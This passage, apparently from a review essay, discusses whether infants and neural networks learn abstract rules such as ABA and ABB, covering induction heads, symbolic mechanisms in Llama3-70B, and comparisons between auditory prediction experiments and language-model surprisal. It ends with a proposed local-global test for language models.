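Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. Infants might have learned a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, so the second experiment used syllables whose voicing didn't distinguish the patterns. They might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA doesn't, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB. All 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. But a listener who registers only whether each syllable matches the one before hears AAB as "same, different" and ABB as "different, same", and could learn either pattern by counting those relations.

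The infant finding is less secure than its influence suggests. *ManyBabies 3* (2025), a study by many infant laboratories, mentions dozens of replications and extensions. But *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison of ABA and ABB with the original stimuli and method on 96 infants in four laboratories and found no difference in looking time. It also cites a meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, which found that the effect depends on the type of stimulus and is less robust than researchers often assume. The design can still be used to test language models, because its logic doesn't depend on what infants do.

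### The networks of 1999

Marcus and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network, a forerunner of the LSTM, to predict the next syllable, and it failed on syllables that were not in its training data. Each syllable had its own input unit, so training on *ga* and *ti* did not change the connections from the unit for *wo*. Other researchers replied with networks that appeared to succeed.

In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, Seidenberg and Elman (1999) defend a network they had trained to classify strings, with feedback on each answer. Marcus objected that whatever supplied the feedback had to apply a rule to every pair of syllables, outputting 1 if they were the same and 0 otherwise. Seidenberg and Elman reply that such feedback doesn't put a rule into the network, which learns similarities among the stimuli that a rule would ignore. Marcus agreed that the network itself had no rule,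 so they disagreed mainly about whether the demonstration had depended on one. Next-token training largely avoids Marcus's objection, because the only feedback is the token that came next.

Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, trained their network on prediction. During the test they froze some of its connections and let the others adapt to the new syllables, repeating each test string ten times. The network predicted what came next more accurately when the string followed the pattern it had trained on. Marcus suspected that it was matching new syllables to old ones, *wo* to *ga* and *fe* to *ti*. He gave an ABA-trained network *wo fe wo* and then tested it on *fe wo fe* and *fe wo wo*. It treated *fe wo fe* as less familiar, even though that string follows ABA, presumably because it had associated *wo* with the third position instead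 of learning the rule. He left open whether infants would make the same mistake.

A third reply, by Christiansen and Curtin, relied on the internal activity of a network they had trained to divide speech into words. They found that a statistical procedure could separate its responses to consistent and inconsistent test strings. Marcus pointed out that with only four different strings and 80 internal units, some dividing line would almost certainly exist by chance. He argued that the internal representation would also have to play a causal role in the network's behaviour. This causal objection also applies to decoding belief states from a transformer, and researchers can answer it with activation patching.

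### Induction heads

Given a prompt of the form A B … A, an attention head called an induction head predicts B, the token that followed the earlier A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two attention layers, because at first the representations of B and the second A have nothing in common. A head in the first layer adds to the representation of B the information that A came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, can then attend from the second A to a token that came after an A, and copy it.

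Like the transition counting that Gibson and colleagues found, this procedure is general but supplies only a local statistic from the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models can depend heavily on it. When researchers switched off all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that induction heads emerge abruptly during training, as in-context learning improves, and that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

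Literal induction isn't enough for an identity rule. Suppose a prompt gives two ABA examples and the start of a third, with a separator between the tokens:

cup ^ moon ^ cup
tree ^ salt ^ tree
lamp ^ frog ^

In the prompt *cup^moon^cup, tree^salt^tree, lamp^frog^*, the examples follow an ABA rule, so the answer is *lamp*. An induction head at the last separator would look up the tokens that followed the five earlier ones, which are *moon*, *cup*, *salt*, *tree* and *frog*, and so would favour a wrong token. Matching a longer stretch doesn't help, because *frog* has occurred only once. If the examples had followed ABB, the answer would be *frog*, but counts of what came next would still favour *moon* and *salt*, which would each have followed two separators while *frog* followed one.

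### Three stages in Llama3-70B

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave prompts of this kind to Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They drew the tokens at random from the English part of its vocabulary and never reused a token between examples in the same prompt. With two complete examples, the model was right on 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts. This is good evidence of an abstract rule by the operational definition used here, although a model could give the same answers by copying the token a fixed distance back.

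Yang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and propose three stages.

| Stage | Where the heads look | What they pass on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol abstraction, early layers | from the third token of an example to the matching token before it | the position of the match (first or second), largely without the token itself |
| Symbolic induction, middle layers | from the end of the prompt to the third token of each example | the role that should come next |
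| Retrieval, late layers | from the end of the prompt to the token with that role in the last example | the token to output |

In the ABA prompt, the early heads mark the second *cup* as a repeat of the first item. The middle heads detect that each example ended with such a repeat and predict another. The late heads look up the first item of the last example, *lamp*.

### The same token in a different role

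The evidence for these stages comes mainly from activation patching. The words below are invented, but they follow the arrangement Yang and colleagues used.

| Run | First example | Second example | Last example | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ABA) | cup moon cup | tree salt tree | lamp frog | lamp |
| 2 (ABB) | moon cup cup | salt tree tree | frog lamp | lamp |
| 3 (ABA) | cup moon cup | tree salt tree | frog lamp | frog |

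Runs 1 and 2 have the same third token in each example and the same correct answer. Only the roles differ, since *cup* repeats the first item in run 1 and the second item in run 2. The researchers copied the activity at these third tokens from run 2 into run 1. If that activity represented only the token *cup*, the answer should stay *lamp*. If it represented "repeat of the second item", the model should shift towards *frog*, the second item of run 1's last example. *Frog* is not the correct answer in either original run, so a shift towards it can't come from copying a finished answer from run 2.

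The model's predictions shifted in this way when the researchers patched early layers at the third tokens or middle layers at the end of the prompt. Copying from run 3 into run 1 tests for the token instead, because the two runs follow the same rule and differ only in the order of the last two words. The answer would change from *lamp* to *frog* if the copied activity carried the token, but stay the same if it carried the role "first item". The token effect appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt, as expected for the retrieval stage.

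The measure is the change in the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If *frog* starts 4 points below *lamp* and ends 1 point above it, the change is 5, which multiplies the odds of *frog* against *lamp* by e⁵, or about 148. If *frog* ends 1 point below *lamp*, the change is 3, but the model still answers *lamp*. A positive value therefore shows that a head influences the choice in the predicted direction, but not necessarily enough to change the answer. The averages come from only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

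Switching heads off tests whether the model needs them. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the highest patching scores in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. They conclude that the highest-scoring heads are necessary and sufficient. "Sufficient" is too strong if it means that these heads could do the task alone, because patching leaves the rest of the network running.

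The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. The scores that identify the two types had a correlation of only 0.13 across the model's heads. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with a score for heads that produce function vectors, which are compact representations of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may compute function vectors through induction over variables. A more modest reading is also possible, that the heads simply signal which of two tasks to do, "repeat the first" or "repeat the second". *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports the distinction between function-vector heads and induction heads. In the three models it compares, switching off function-vector heads reduced performance on tasks with a few examples more than switching off induction heads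 did.

### Training data that hide a missing rule

Researchers can't retrain Llama3-70B on different data to see when such a mechanism develops. So in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch. Each prompt had one example and a two-token query, such as *cup moon cup lamp frog*, and the network had to supply the sixth token.

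They also used a stricter measure than a change in logits. They averaged the activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the averages should cancel out the particular tokens and leave the role. They then added this difference to the activity in new prompts, at every layer. The flip rate is the share of these prompts for which the network's answer became exactly the one the opposite rule requires. The table gives flip rates for networks when they first reached 95 per cent accuracy, except in the first row's least varied case, where the networks never learned to handle new prompts.

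| What varied | Least varied data | Most varied data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

An ordinary test is enough to show that the networks trained on 200 prompts had only memorised them. The results in the other rows are more troubling, because those networks answered new prompts correctly even when the flip rate was low.

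A small vocabulary makes this possible. With 50 tokens, there are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples of the two rules. The two million training prompts contain each example about 400 times, so a network could learn separately for each one whether to copy the first or second query token. Most test prompts are new, because there are 11 million possible prompts, but they contain examples that also appeared in training. With 10,000 tokens, there are 200 million possible examples, and two million prompts can cover at most 1 per cent of them, so a network needs a more general method than memorizing each example.

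In the experiment in the last row, Li and Webb tied tokens to roles. When all tokens are tied, half appear only as A during training and half only as B, so a network can tell the rule from the third token without comparing it with the others. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near 100 per cent, because those prompts preserve the association. Li and Webb then swapped the two sets of tokens, which is a larger version of the test Marcus devised for *fe* and *wo*. Networks trained with every token tied to a role failed this test when the vocabulary was 100 tokens, but with a larger vocabulary they succeeded however many tokens were tied.

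Ordinary test accuracy therefore can't show whether a model learned a rule or a statistic linking tokens to roles. Even the reversed test misses one such statistic, which arises if red tokens always filled role A in training and blue tokens always filled role B.

| Strategy | Ordinary ABA: red1 blue1 red1, red2 blue2 | Reversed ABA: blue1 red1 blue1, blue2 red2 | ABB, one colour: red1 red2 red2, red3 red4 |
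| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the tokens | red2 | blue2 | red4 |
| If the third token is red, copy the first query token; if blue, the second | red2 | red2 (wrong) | red3 (wrong) |
| Copy the query token of the same colour as the third token | red2 | blue2 | no basis for choosing |

The networks that failed on reversed roles behaved as if they used the second strategy. Those that passed could have used either of the others. Colour matching seems less likely with a large vocabulary, because the network would have to learn the colour of thousands of tokens. Testing the networks on prompts with only one colour would show whether they rely on it.

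The flip rate is also ambiguous. A low value could mean that the network compares tokens at another position, since the intervention changes only the third one. With 100 tokens and two rules in both cases, the flip rate was 5 per cent in the vocabulary experiment but 98 per cent in the tied-token experiment when no tokens were tied. The tied-token experiment used five million training prompts instead of two million, and small differences in how long the networks had trained may also have mattered.

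Training time matters with small vocabularies. Networks with 50 or 100 tokens first reached high accuracy with a low flip rate, and the flip rate rose sharply only much later. With 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, took longer to reach that accuracy but already had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Some of Gibson and colleagues' networks switched the other way, from a general procedure to recall. However, recall predicted their training data better, whereas here both solutions can give the right answer.

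### Networks without attention

A network can learn the rule without attention, although the three-stage account is about attention heads. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, such as the separate keys, queries and values that attention uses. Two modified networks still had flip rates of 100 per cent, and a third averaged about 90 per cent. Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no attention that receives all the tokens at once. With 10,000 tokens, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Like the transformer, it failed on reversed roles when the vocabulary was small and many tokens were tied.

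This weakens the claim that networks need built-in machinery for variables, but it doesn't overturn what Marcus and colleagues said about the networks of 1999. Those networks had to handle syllables whose input units had never been active in training, whereas Li and Webb's had trained on every token in the vocabulary and only needed to handle new combinations of them. How the perceptron applies the rule is still unknown.

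The work also only partly replicates the study of Llama3-70B, and Webb co-wrote both. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two query tokens in separate parts of the activity at the last position, and later layers rearranged these according to the rule so that the right token reached the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require a greater variety of rules, but they haven't tested this.

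In a second task, the networks read two pairs and a query, as in *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob*, and had to answer *tall*. Li and Webb report that the networks gave each pair an abstract label and used it to find the answer. Swapping the labels changed the answer in every case when no tokens were tied to a role, and in 44 per cent of cases when all were. But an ordinary induction head could also solve this task by finding the earlier *Bob* and copying the next token, so a correct answer is not evidence that a network used labels.

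### From an invariant representation to a symbol

In both studies, the patched activity represents a role in a way that carries over to other tokens and affects the answer. Whether it counts as a symbol depends on the definition. Marcus defined a rule as an open-ended relationship that accepts arbitrary items, and the behaviour of Llama3-70B comes close to that. Seidenberg and Elman described a rule as insensitive to the incidental features of its items. The model does not fully meet that standard, because the outputs of its symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also retain some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues accept that the model only approximates their scheme, and suggest that this may be why language models reason better about some content than other content.

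Having only two rules is a more serious limitation. A single signal with two settings, "matches the first" and "matches the second", would produce the patching results and the flip rates. Even in the networks trained on ten rules, the intervention switched between only two patterns, ABABA and ABABB. A variable in the usual sense can also be used in rules the learner hasn't met. Researchers could train a network on some five-token patterns, withhold others such as ABCBA, and give it one example of a withheld pattern in the prompt. If the network completed a new string correctly, and patching the role of a single position changed the answer as the new pattern requires, a two-way switch could not explain the result.

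## What carries over from hearing to token sequences

A brain response to a sound and a language model's surprisal at a token can both show that an item was unexpected. Researchers can therefore use the same experimental designs on listeners and models, but can't always draw the same conclusions. The table lists five differences and what still carries over despite each one.

| | Listener | Language model | What carries over |
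| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | a brain response, from which researchers infer an expectation | the probability of every possible next token | comparing the same item in two contexts |
| Repetition | neurons adapt and respond less | the model copies from the prompt and expects a repeat | neither explains a strong reaction to a repeat |
| Learning the regularity | a block of trials, usually after other blocks | a prompt, which starts afresh each time | reversing the common and the rare pattern |
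| Time | sounds and silences have durations | tokens have only an order | tests of which item comes next, but not of when |
| Earlier experience | a lifetime of sounds that nobody recorded | a training corpus, which researchers can sometimes search | testing with items that have no relevant counts |

### Responses, repetition and experience

Hearing researchers still disagree about whether responses to unexpected sounds show that the brain predicts. That question doesn't arise for a language model, because its output is a prediction. But surprisal is a single number for each token, while a brain response has a time course and a location. Huang and colleagues could attribute an early part of the mismatch negativity to an improbable transition and a later part to an improbable sequence. A token's surprisal alone doesn't show how much comes from the transition and how much from the longer pattern.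 Researchers have to design sequences that separate the two, as the local–global design does, or look inside the network.

The standard objection to treating a strong response to a rare tone as evidence of prediction is that adaptation could explain it. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026), which uses language models to score papers rather than testing the models, defines a "global oddball" partly as one that adaptation does not cause. A language model's surprisal at a repeated token may be low for a different reason, which is that induction heads copy whatever followed that token earlier in the prompt. This copying is a form of prediction, but it relies on a literal count. Adaptation and copying both reduce the response to a fifth A in a row, so neither can explain a strong response to AAAAA where AAAAB is common.

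Counts of how often the whole pattern occurs can still explain that reaction. *Erroneous predictive coding across brain hierarchies in a non-human primate model* describes a model of the local–global task in which one level learns the probability of each transition and a higher level learns the probability of each sequence. Earlier work had found that this model fits brain responses well. The model produces a global error without any rule that would apply to new tones, so a global effect in a language model wouldn't show that the language model had learned such a rule.

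A prompt gives researchers more control than a block of sounds. They can clear it and start again with no trace of the previous block, because the weights haven't changed. They can also end thousands of different prompts with the same trial. This removes much of the uncertainty about earlier experience, since the trial's sequence appeared equally often in training whatever precedes it in the prompt. A difference in the model's responses after two prompts could still depend on training, for example if the corpus contained similar puzzles. The comparison shows that the model applies a regularity from the prompt, but not when it acquired the ability to do so.

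Experimenters can also state a rule instead of demonstrating it. *Adjudicating Between Local and Global Architectures of Predictive Processing* (Tabas and von Kriegstein, 2021) describes an fMRI experiment in which people knew that each sequence would contain one odd tone, in position 4, 5 or 6. If the tone had not yet come, its probability was 1/3 at position 4, 1/2 at position 5 and 1 at position 6 (a surprisal of 1.58, 1 and 0 bits), while the overall proportion of odd tones stayed the same. Responses in two auditory regions below the cortex followed these expectations. Researchers could give a language model the same instruction, but success would show only that the model can apply a rule it has been given. To test whether it can infer one, they would have to give it examples without describing the rule.

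Timing carries over least well, because a sequence of tokens has no equivalent of a jittered interval. A separator can mark the end of a trial, as a pause does, but the separator is also a token that the model can count.

### Human responses as a yardstick

Research on reading suggests that a model whose surprisal matches the responses of people who use rules may not use rules itself. Michaelov and Levy compared the surprisal of three families of transformers, saved at many points in training, with eye-tracking data from 470 people who read short passages and 14 who read a novel. The more closely a saved version's surprisal followed bigram counts, the better it matched how long readers looked at a word before first moving on. Across versions, the correlation between these two measures of fit was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model family and the readers.

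Counts taken directly from text produced a similar pattern. Single-word and bigram surprisal correlated best with reading times, and longer n-grams did progressively worse. Michaelov and Levy suggest that speed explains this pattern. Readers usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start preparing that eye movement before it has fully processed the preceding word. Any prediction affecting the movement may therefore have to rely on shallow information about the context.

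They don't claim that people use only n-grams. Longer dependencies also affect reading, and better language models do match the N400, the brain response to words that don't fit, more closely. So whether a model appears human-like depends on which human response researchers choose. In brain imaging, it may also depend on what they measure in the model. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) compared 17 transformers on two fMRI datasets and found that the surprisal of larger models fitted worse, as it does for reading times. The same paper cites earlier studies in which the internal activity of larger models fitted brain images better.

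Music allows a similar comparison with less influence from word meaning. In *MEX*, Bjare, Bouquillard and colleagues (2026) provide four tests for models that predict music from audio, and apply the tests to two transformers.

| Test | Result for the two transformers | What else could explain success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does surprisal fall when a section returns? | yes, by 0.004 to 0.11 standard deviations | copying from the earlier section |
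| Does surprisal peak where sections begin? | partly, with many peaks elsewhere | sudden changes in the sound |
| Does surprisal agree with IDyOM, an n-gram model of melody? | correlations of 0.37 to 0.62 | n-gram statistics |
| Does surprisal help predict listeners' EEG? | yes, by a small amount | features of the sound other than loudness |

None of these tests was designed to detect abstract rules. The test on returning sections could do so if researchers moved the second occurrence to another key. The notes would change but the intervals between them would stay the same, so a model that had learned only particular notes should benefit less from the first occurrence. The EEG analysis controlled for the rise and fall of loudness, but other acoustic properties could still explain the result. Bjare and colleagues say it remains unclear whether neural networks have any advantage over n-gram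 models in predicting responses to melodies.

Noguchi, Akama and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation and Acoustic Neural Network Representations Enhance Music Identification from Brain Activity*, trained networks to identify which of ten songs a person was hearing from three seconds of EEG. Accuracy averaged 82.3 per cent without preliminary training, 85.5 per cent when a network first learned to predict a music model's surprisal from the EEG, and 85.9 per cent when it first learned to predict acoustic features. Combining the two gave 88.1 per cent, so surprisal probably adds something that the acoustic features miss. But expectations based on transitions, longer counts or rules can each provide a useful signal, and the experiment didn't compare them.

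### Networks with brain-like responses

Other researchers start with a network and look for signals that resemble those in the brain. In *Structure from rank*, Chen, Pitti and colleagues (2026) built a network that converts speech into patterns of order. Each 23-millisecond slice of sound activates one numbered unit most strongly. The network takes six of these numbers at a time and keeps only their ranks, so different sounds can share one pattern. With three numbers, for example, (40, 12, 77) and (51, 30, 90) both become (2, 1, 3).

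In their version of a global violation, the researchers shuffled the fifth chunk of a sound stream so that its ranks formed a pattern absent from training. The entropy of the rank layer peaked at that chunk, and they compare this peak to the P3b. Entropy here measures how widely activity is spread across the layer after a chunk arrives, not uncertainty in predicting the next item.

The result is weak evidence that a network can learn an abstract rule, because Chen and colleagues programmed the conversion to ranks. The network also has one unit for each rank pattern it met in training. A familiar pattern produces the maximum activation of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/36, or about 1.49, and an unfamiliar pattern always produces less. A simple threshold can therefore detect every new pattern. As the activation formula guarantees, they report no errors in detecting violations of rank in tests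 of 2,000 examples each.

The network also couldn't reliably perform the original hearing task, because when two numbers are equal, it gives the earlier one the lower rank. AAAAA therefore becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and so does AAAAB whenever B has the higher number. This problem didn't arise in the experiment, which had no blocks of common and rare patterns. The experiment does show that a table of relations can produce a P3b-like peak if something else has already extracted the relations.

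In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) converted 700 Bach compositions into tokens, each recording which of the 12 pitch classes were sounding. A new token began whenever this set changed, so the sequence contained no timing information. They added random noise to the tokens and trained recurrent networks to recover the current one. The training did not reward the networks for predicting the next token.

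They then froze each network and fitted a linear readout to test whether its activity contained information about the next token. For comparison, they fitted two predictors without memory, one given the same noisy token as the network and the other given the current token without noise. In networks with 64 units, the readout outperformed both predictors when the standard deviation of the noise was between 0.15 and 0.4. At lower noise levels, it did about as well as the predictor given the clean token, and at higher levels it did worse than that predictor.

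Intermediate noise probably matters because it can push an observed pitch class, coded as 0 or 1, across the midpoint. Suppose the 12 values in a token are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each is observed with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The chance of recovering the whole token from one observation is then Φ(1/(2σ))¹², where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

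| Noise (σ) | Chance of recovering the token from one observation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.40 | 26% |

With little noise, the current observation is enough. With moderate noise, knowing what usually follows the earlier tokens helps correct mistakes. With a lot of noise, the earlier tokens are also too uncertain to help much.

The networks also showed a response like a prediction error. In one piece, the size of the change in a network's activity correlated at 0.85 with the readout's prediction error. Much of this came from the music itself, because a large change of notes tends to be both hard to predict and hard to process. After controlling for how much the notes changed, the average correlation for 64-unit networks peaked at 0.29. So an error-like response can develop in a system that was never trained to predict.

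The comparison does not show that the networks learned more than local statistics. Both memoryless predictors use only one token, so a network could beat them by using two or three. The predictors also add up the separate influence of each pitch class, so unlike a full table of chord transitions, they can't capture that a particular combination of notes has its own usual continuation. Testing the readout against such a table, and against longer n-gram models, would show whether the networks had learned anything that transition counts don't capture.

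### Coin flips in a prompt

The closest precedent for a token version of these experiments is *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which tested older GPT models. GPT-3.5 was given sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as 011. After a few flips, the model continued with flips that looked random, but once the sequence was long enough, it switched sharply to repeating the pattern. Its answers about whether a sequence was random changed just as suddenly.

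Neither result requires an abstract rule. In this pattern, the last two flips always determine the next: 01 is followed by 1, 11 by 0, and 10 by 1. The first five flips contain all three cases, so trigram counts from the prompt are enough to continue the pattern. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a Markov chain with a long enough memory can represent such patterns.

They interpret the sharp switch as evidence that the model selects one hypothesis instead of averaging several. But averaging can also produce a fairly sharp switch. Each flip that fits the pattern has a probability of 1 if the pattern is real and 1/2 if the coin is fair, so it doubles the odds of the pattern. Six such flips change odds of 8 to 1 against the pattern into 8 to 1 in favour. The experiment is more useful as a guide to designing tests. An average over many prompts can make sudden changes look gradual, so researchers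 should vary the number of examples and examine individual prompts.

### A local–global test for a language model

There appears to be no published local–global test of a pretrained language model. The design below is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are predictions.

The simplest version copies the hearing experiment. Each prompt contains 50 trials of five tokens, with a separator after each trial. In one kind of prompt, 40 trials are A A A A B and 10 are A A A A A. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Both kinds end with an unfinished trial, A A A A, and the researcher reads the model's probabilities for A and B as the next token.

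As in hearing, a model that expects B in the first prompt has used more than first-order transitions, but counts of five-item patterns would be enough to produce that expectation.

To remove those counts, every trial must use words that haven't appeared in earlier trials. In one kind of prompt, most trials look like *cup cup cup cup moon* and *tree tree tree tree salt*. In the other, most look like *cup cup cup cup cup*. Both prompts end with *lamp lamp lamp lamp*, and the measure is the probability of another *lamp*. If 80 per cent of the trials follow the common pattern, different strategies give the following probabilities.

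| What the model uses | Mostly changes | Mostly repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has followed *lamp* so far | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which words came fifth in earlier trials | 0 | 0 |
| How often a word repeats the one before it | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Whether the fifth word repeats the fourth | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first two strategies, literal transitions and copying, predict no difference between the prompts, so any reliable difference would be evidence that the model represents "same" and "different" separately from particular words. Such a representation would count as an abstract rule under the operational definition used here, because the model has no relevant counts for *lamp* that differ between the prompts.

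The size of the difference shows how much of the pattern the rule covers. Each trial has four pairs of neighbouring words. In the prompt where changes are common, an average of 0.8 pairs per trial contain a change, so the overall rate of repeats is 0.80. A repeated *lamp* would be just 0.25 bits more surprising there than in the other prompt if the model tracked only this rate, but 2 bits more surprising if it had learned what usually happens in fifth place. Tracking the overall rate would also affect the second, third and fourth words, while learning the pattern would affect only the fifth.

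A further control keeps the rate of repeats constant. One prompt contains only trials like *cup cup cup cup moon*, and the other only trials like *cup cup cup moon moon*. Every trial has two different words, three repeats and one change. After *lamp lamp lamp*, a model that has learned the pattern should give another *lamp* a probability of 1 in the first prompt and 0 in the second. A model that used only the overall rate of repeats would give 0.75 in both. A model that used only the frequency of what follows a repeat, counting separators, would give 0.67 and 0.33, so an intermediate result would suggest a rule based on only the last few words.

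In the original hearing design, researchers can compare the rare ending with the common one inside a block because there are only two tones. That comparison doesn't work with new words, because a repeat can only be *lamp* but a change can be any of thousands of words. If a model has learned the pattern perfectly and spreads the probability of a change evenly over 1,000 words, each word gets only a thousandth of that probability.

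| Ending | Mostly changes | Mostly repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another *lamp* | 2.3 bits | 0.3 bits |
| A particular new word | 10.3 bits | 12.3 bits |

In the prompt where changes are common, the common ending has a surprisal of 10.3 bits and the rare one 2.3. Comparing them directly would suggest that the model had learned the wrong pattern. The researcher must compare the same ending across the two prompts, which cancels out the effect of the number of possible words.

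### Separators, counterbalancing and omissions

The hearing experiments already contain most of the necessary controls. In *Brainstem fMRI signaling of surprise across different types of deviant stimuli*, for example, the experimenters varied which tone was repeated. In the token version, each word should likewise be the repeated word as often as the new one. Researchers should also check that every word is a single token, and the same token in all five places, because many models encode a word after a space differently from the same word at the start of a line.

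The most recent trials must also match across the two prompts, because a model might respond only to the last one or two. The last two trials before the test could be one change and one repeat, in the same order in both prompts. A model that used only those two trials would then show no difference. A prompt can also open with the common pattern alone, as the blocks in *Constructing the hierarchy of predictive auditory sequences in the marmoset brain* did, and the researcher can insert the test after 5, 10, 20 or 40 trials to see when the difference emerges.

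An omission condition is harder to transfer. In some of the marmoset experiments, the violation was a missing fifth tone. Deleting the fifth word from a prompt moves the separator forward, and a separator right after a repeated word is more common where repeats are common. Even for a model that had learned only what tends to follow a repeat, the separator would have a surprisal of 2.2 bits where repeats are common and 4.0 bits where changes are common, calculated from the 80 and 20 per cent proportions. Ending each trial with a fixed word, the token equivalent of a click, wouldn't help, because that word would move forward in the same way after a deletion.

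An explicit blank avoids this problem, but its surprisal doesn't show whether the model predicted a repeat or a change. If 10 per cent of the trials in both prompts have a blank in fifth place, a model that has learned the pattern will give the blank a surprisal of 3.3 bits in both. Surprisal depends only on how likely the blank was, whereas a brain response to silence may also vary with what the listener expected to hear.

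The omission condition is therefore better suited to measurements inside the network. At the blank, the current token and the four words before it are identical in the two prompts. Researchers could test whether the activity at that point differs with the word the model predicted. A difference might reflect only the type of prompt, so they should then copy the activity from one prompt to the other. If the activity represents the predicted word, copying it should change the model's answer to a later question about the missing word, from a repeat to a new word or the reverse.
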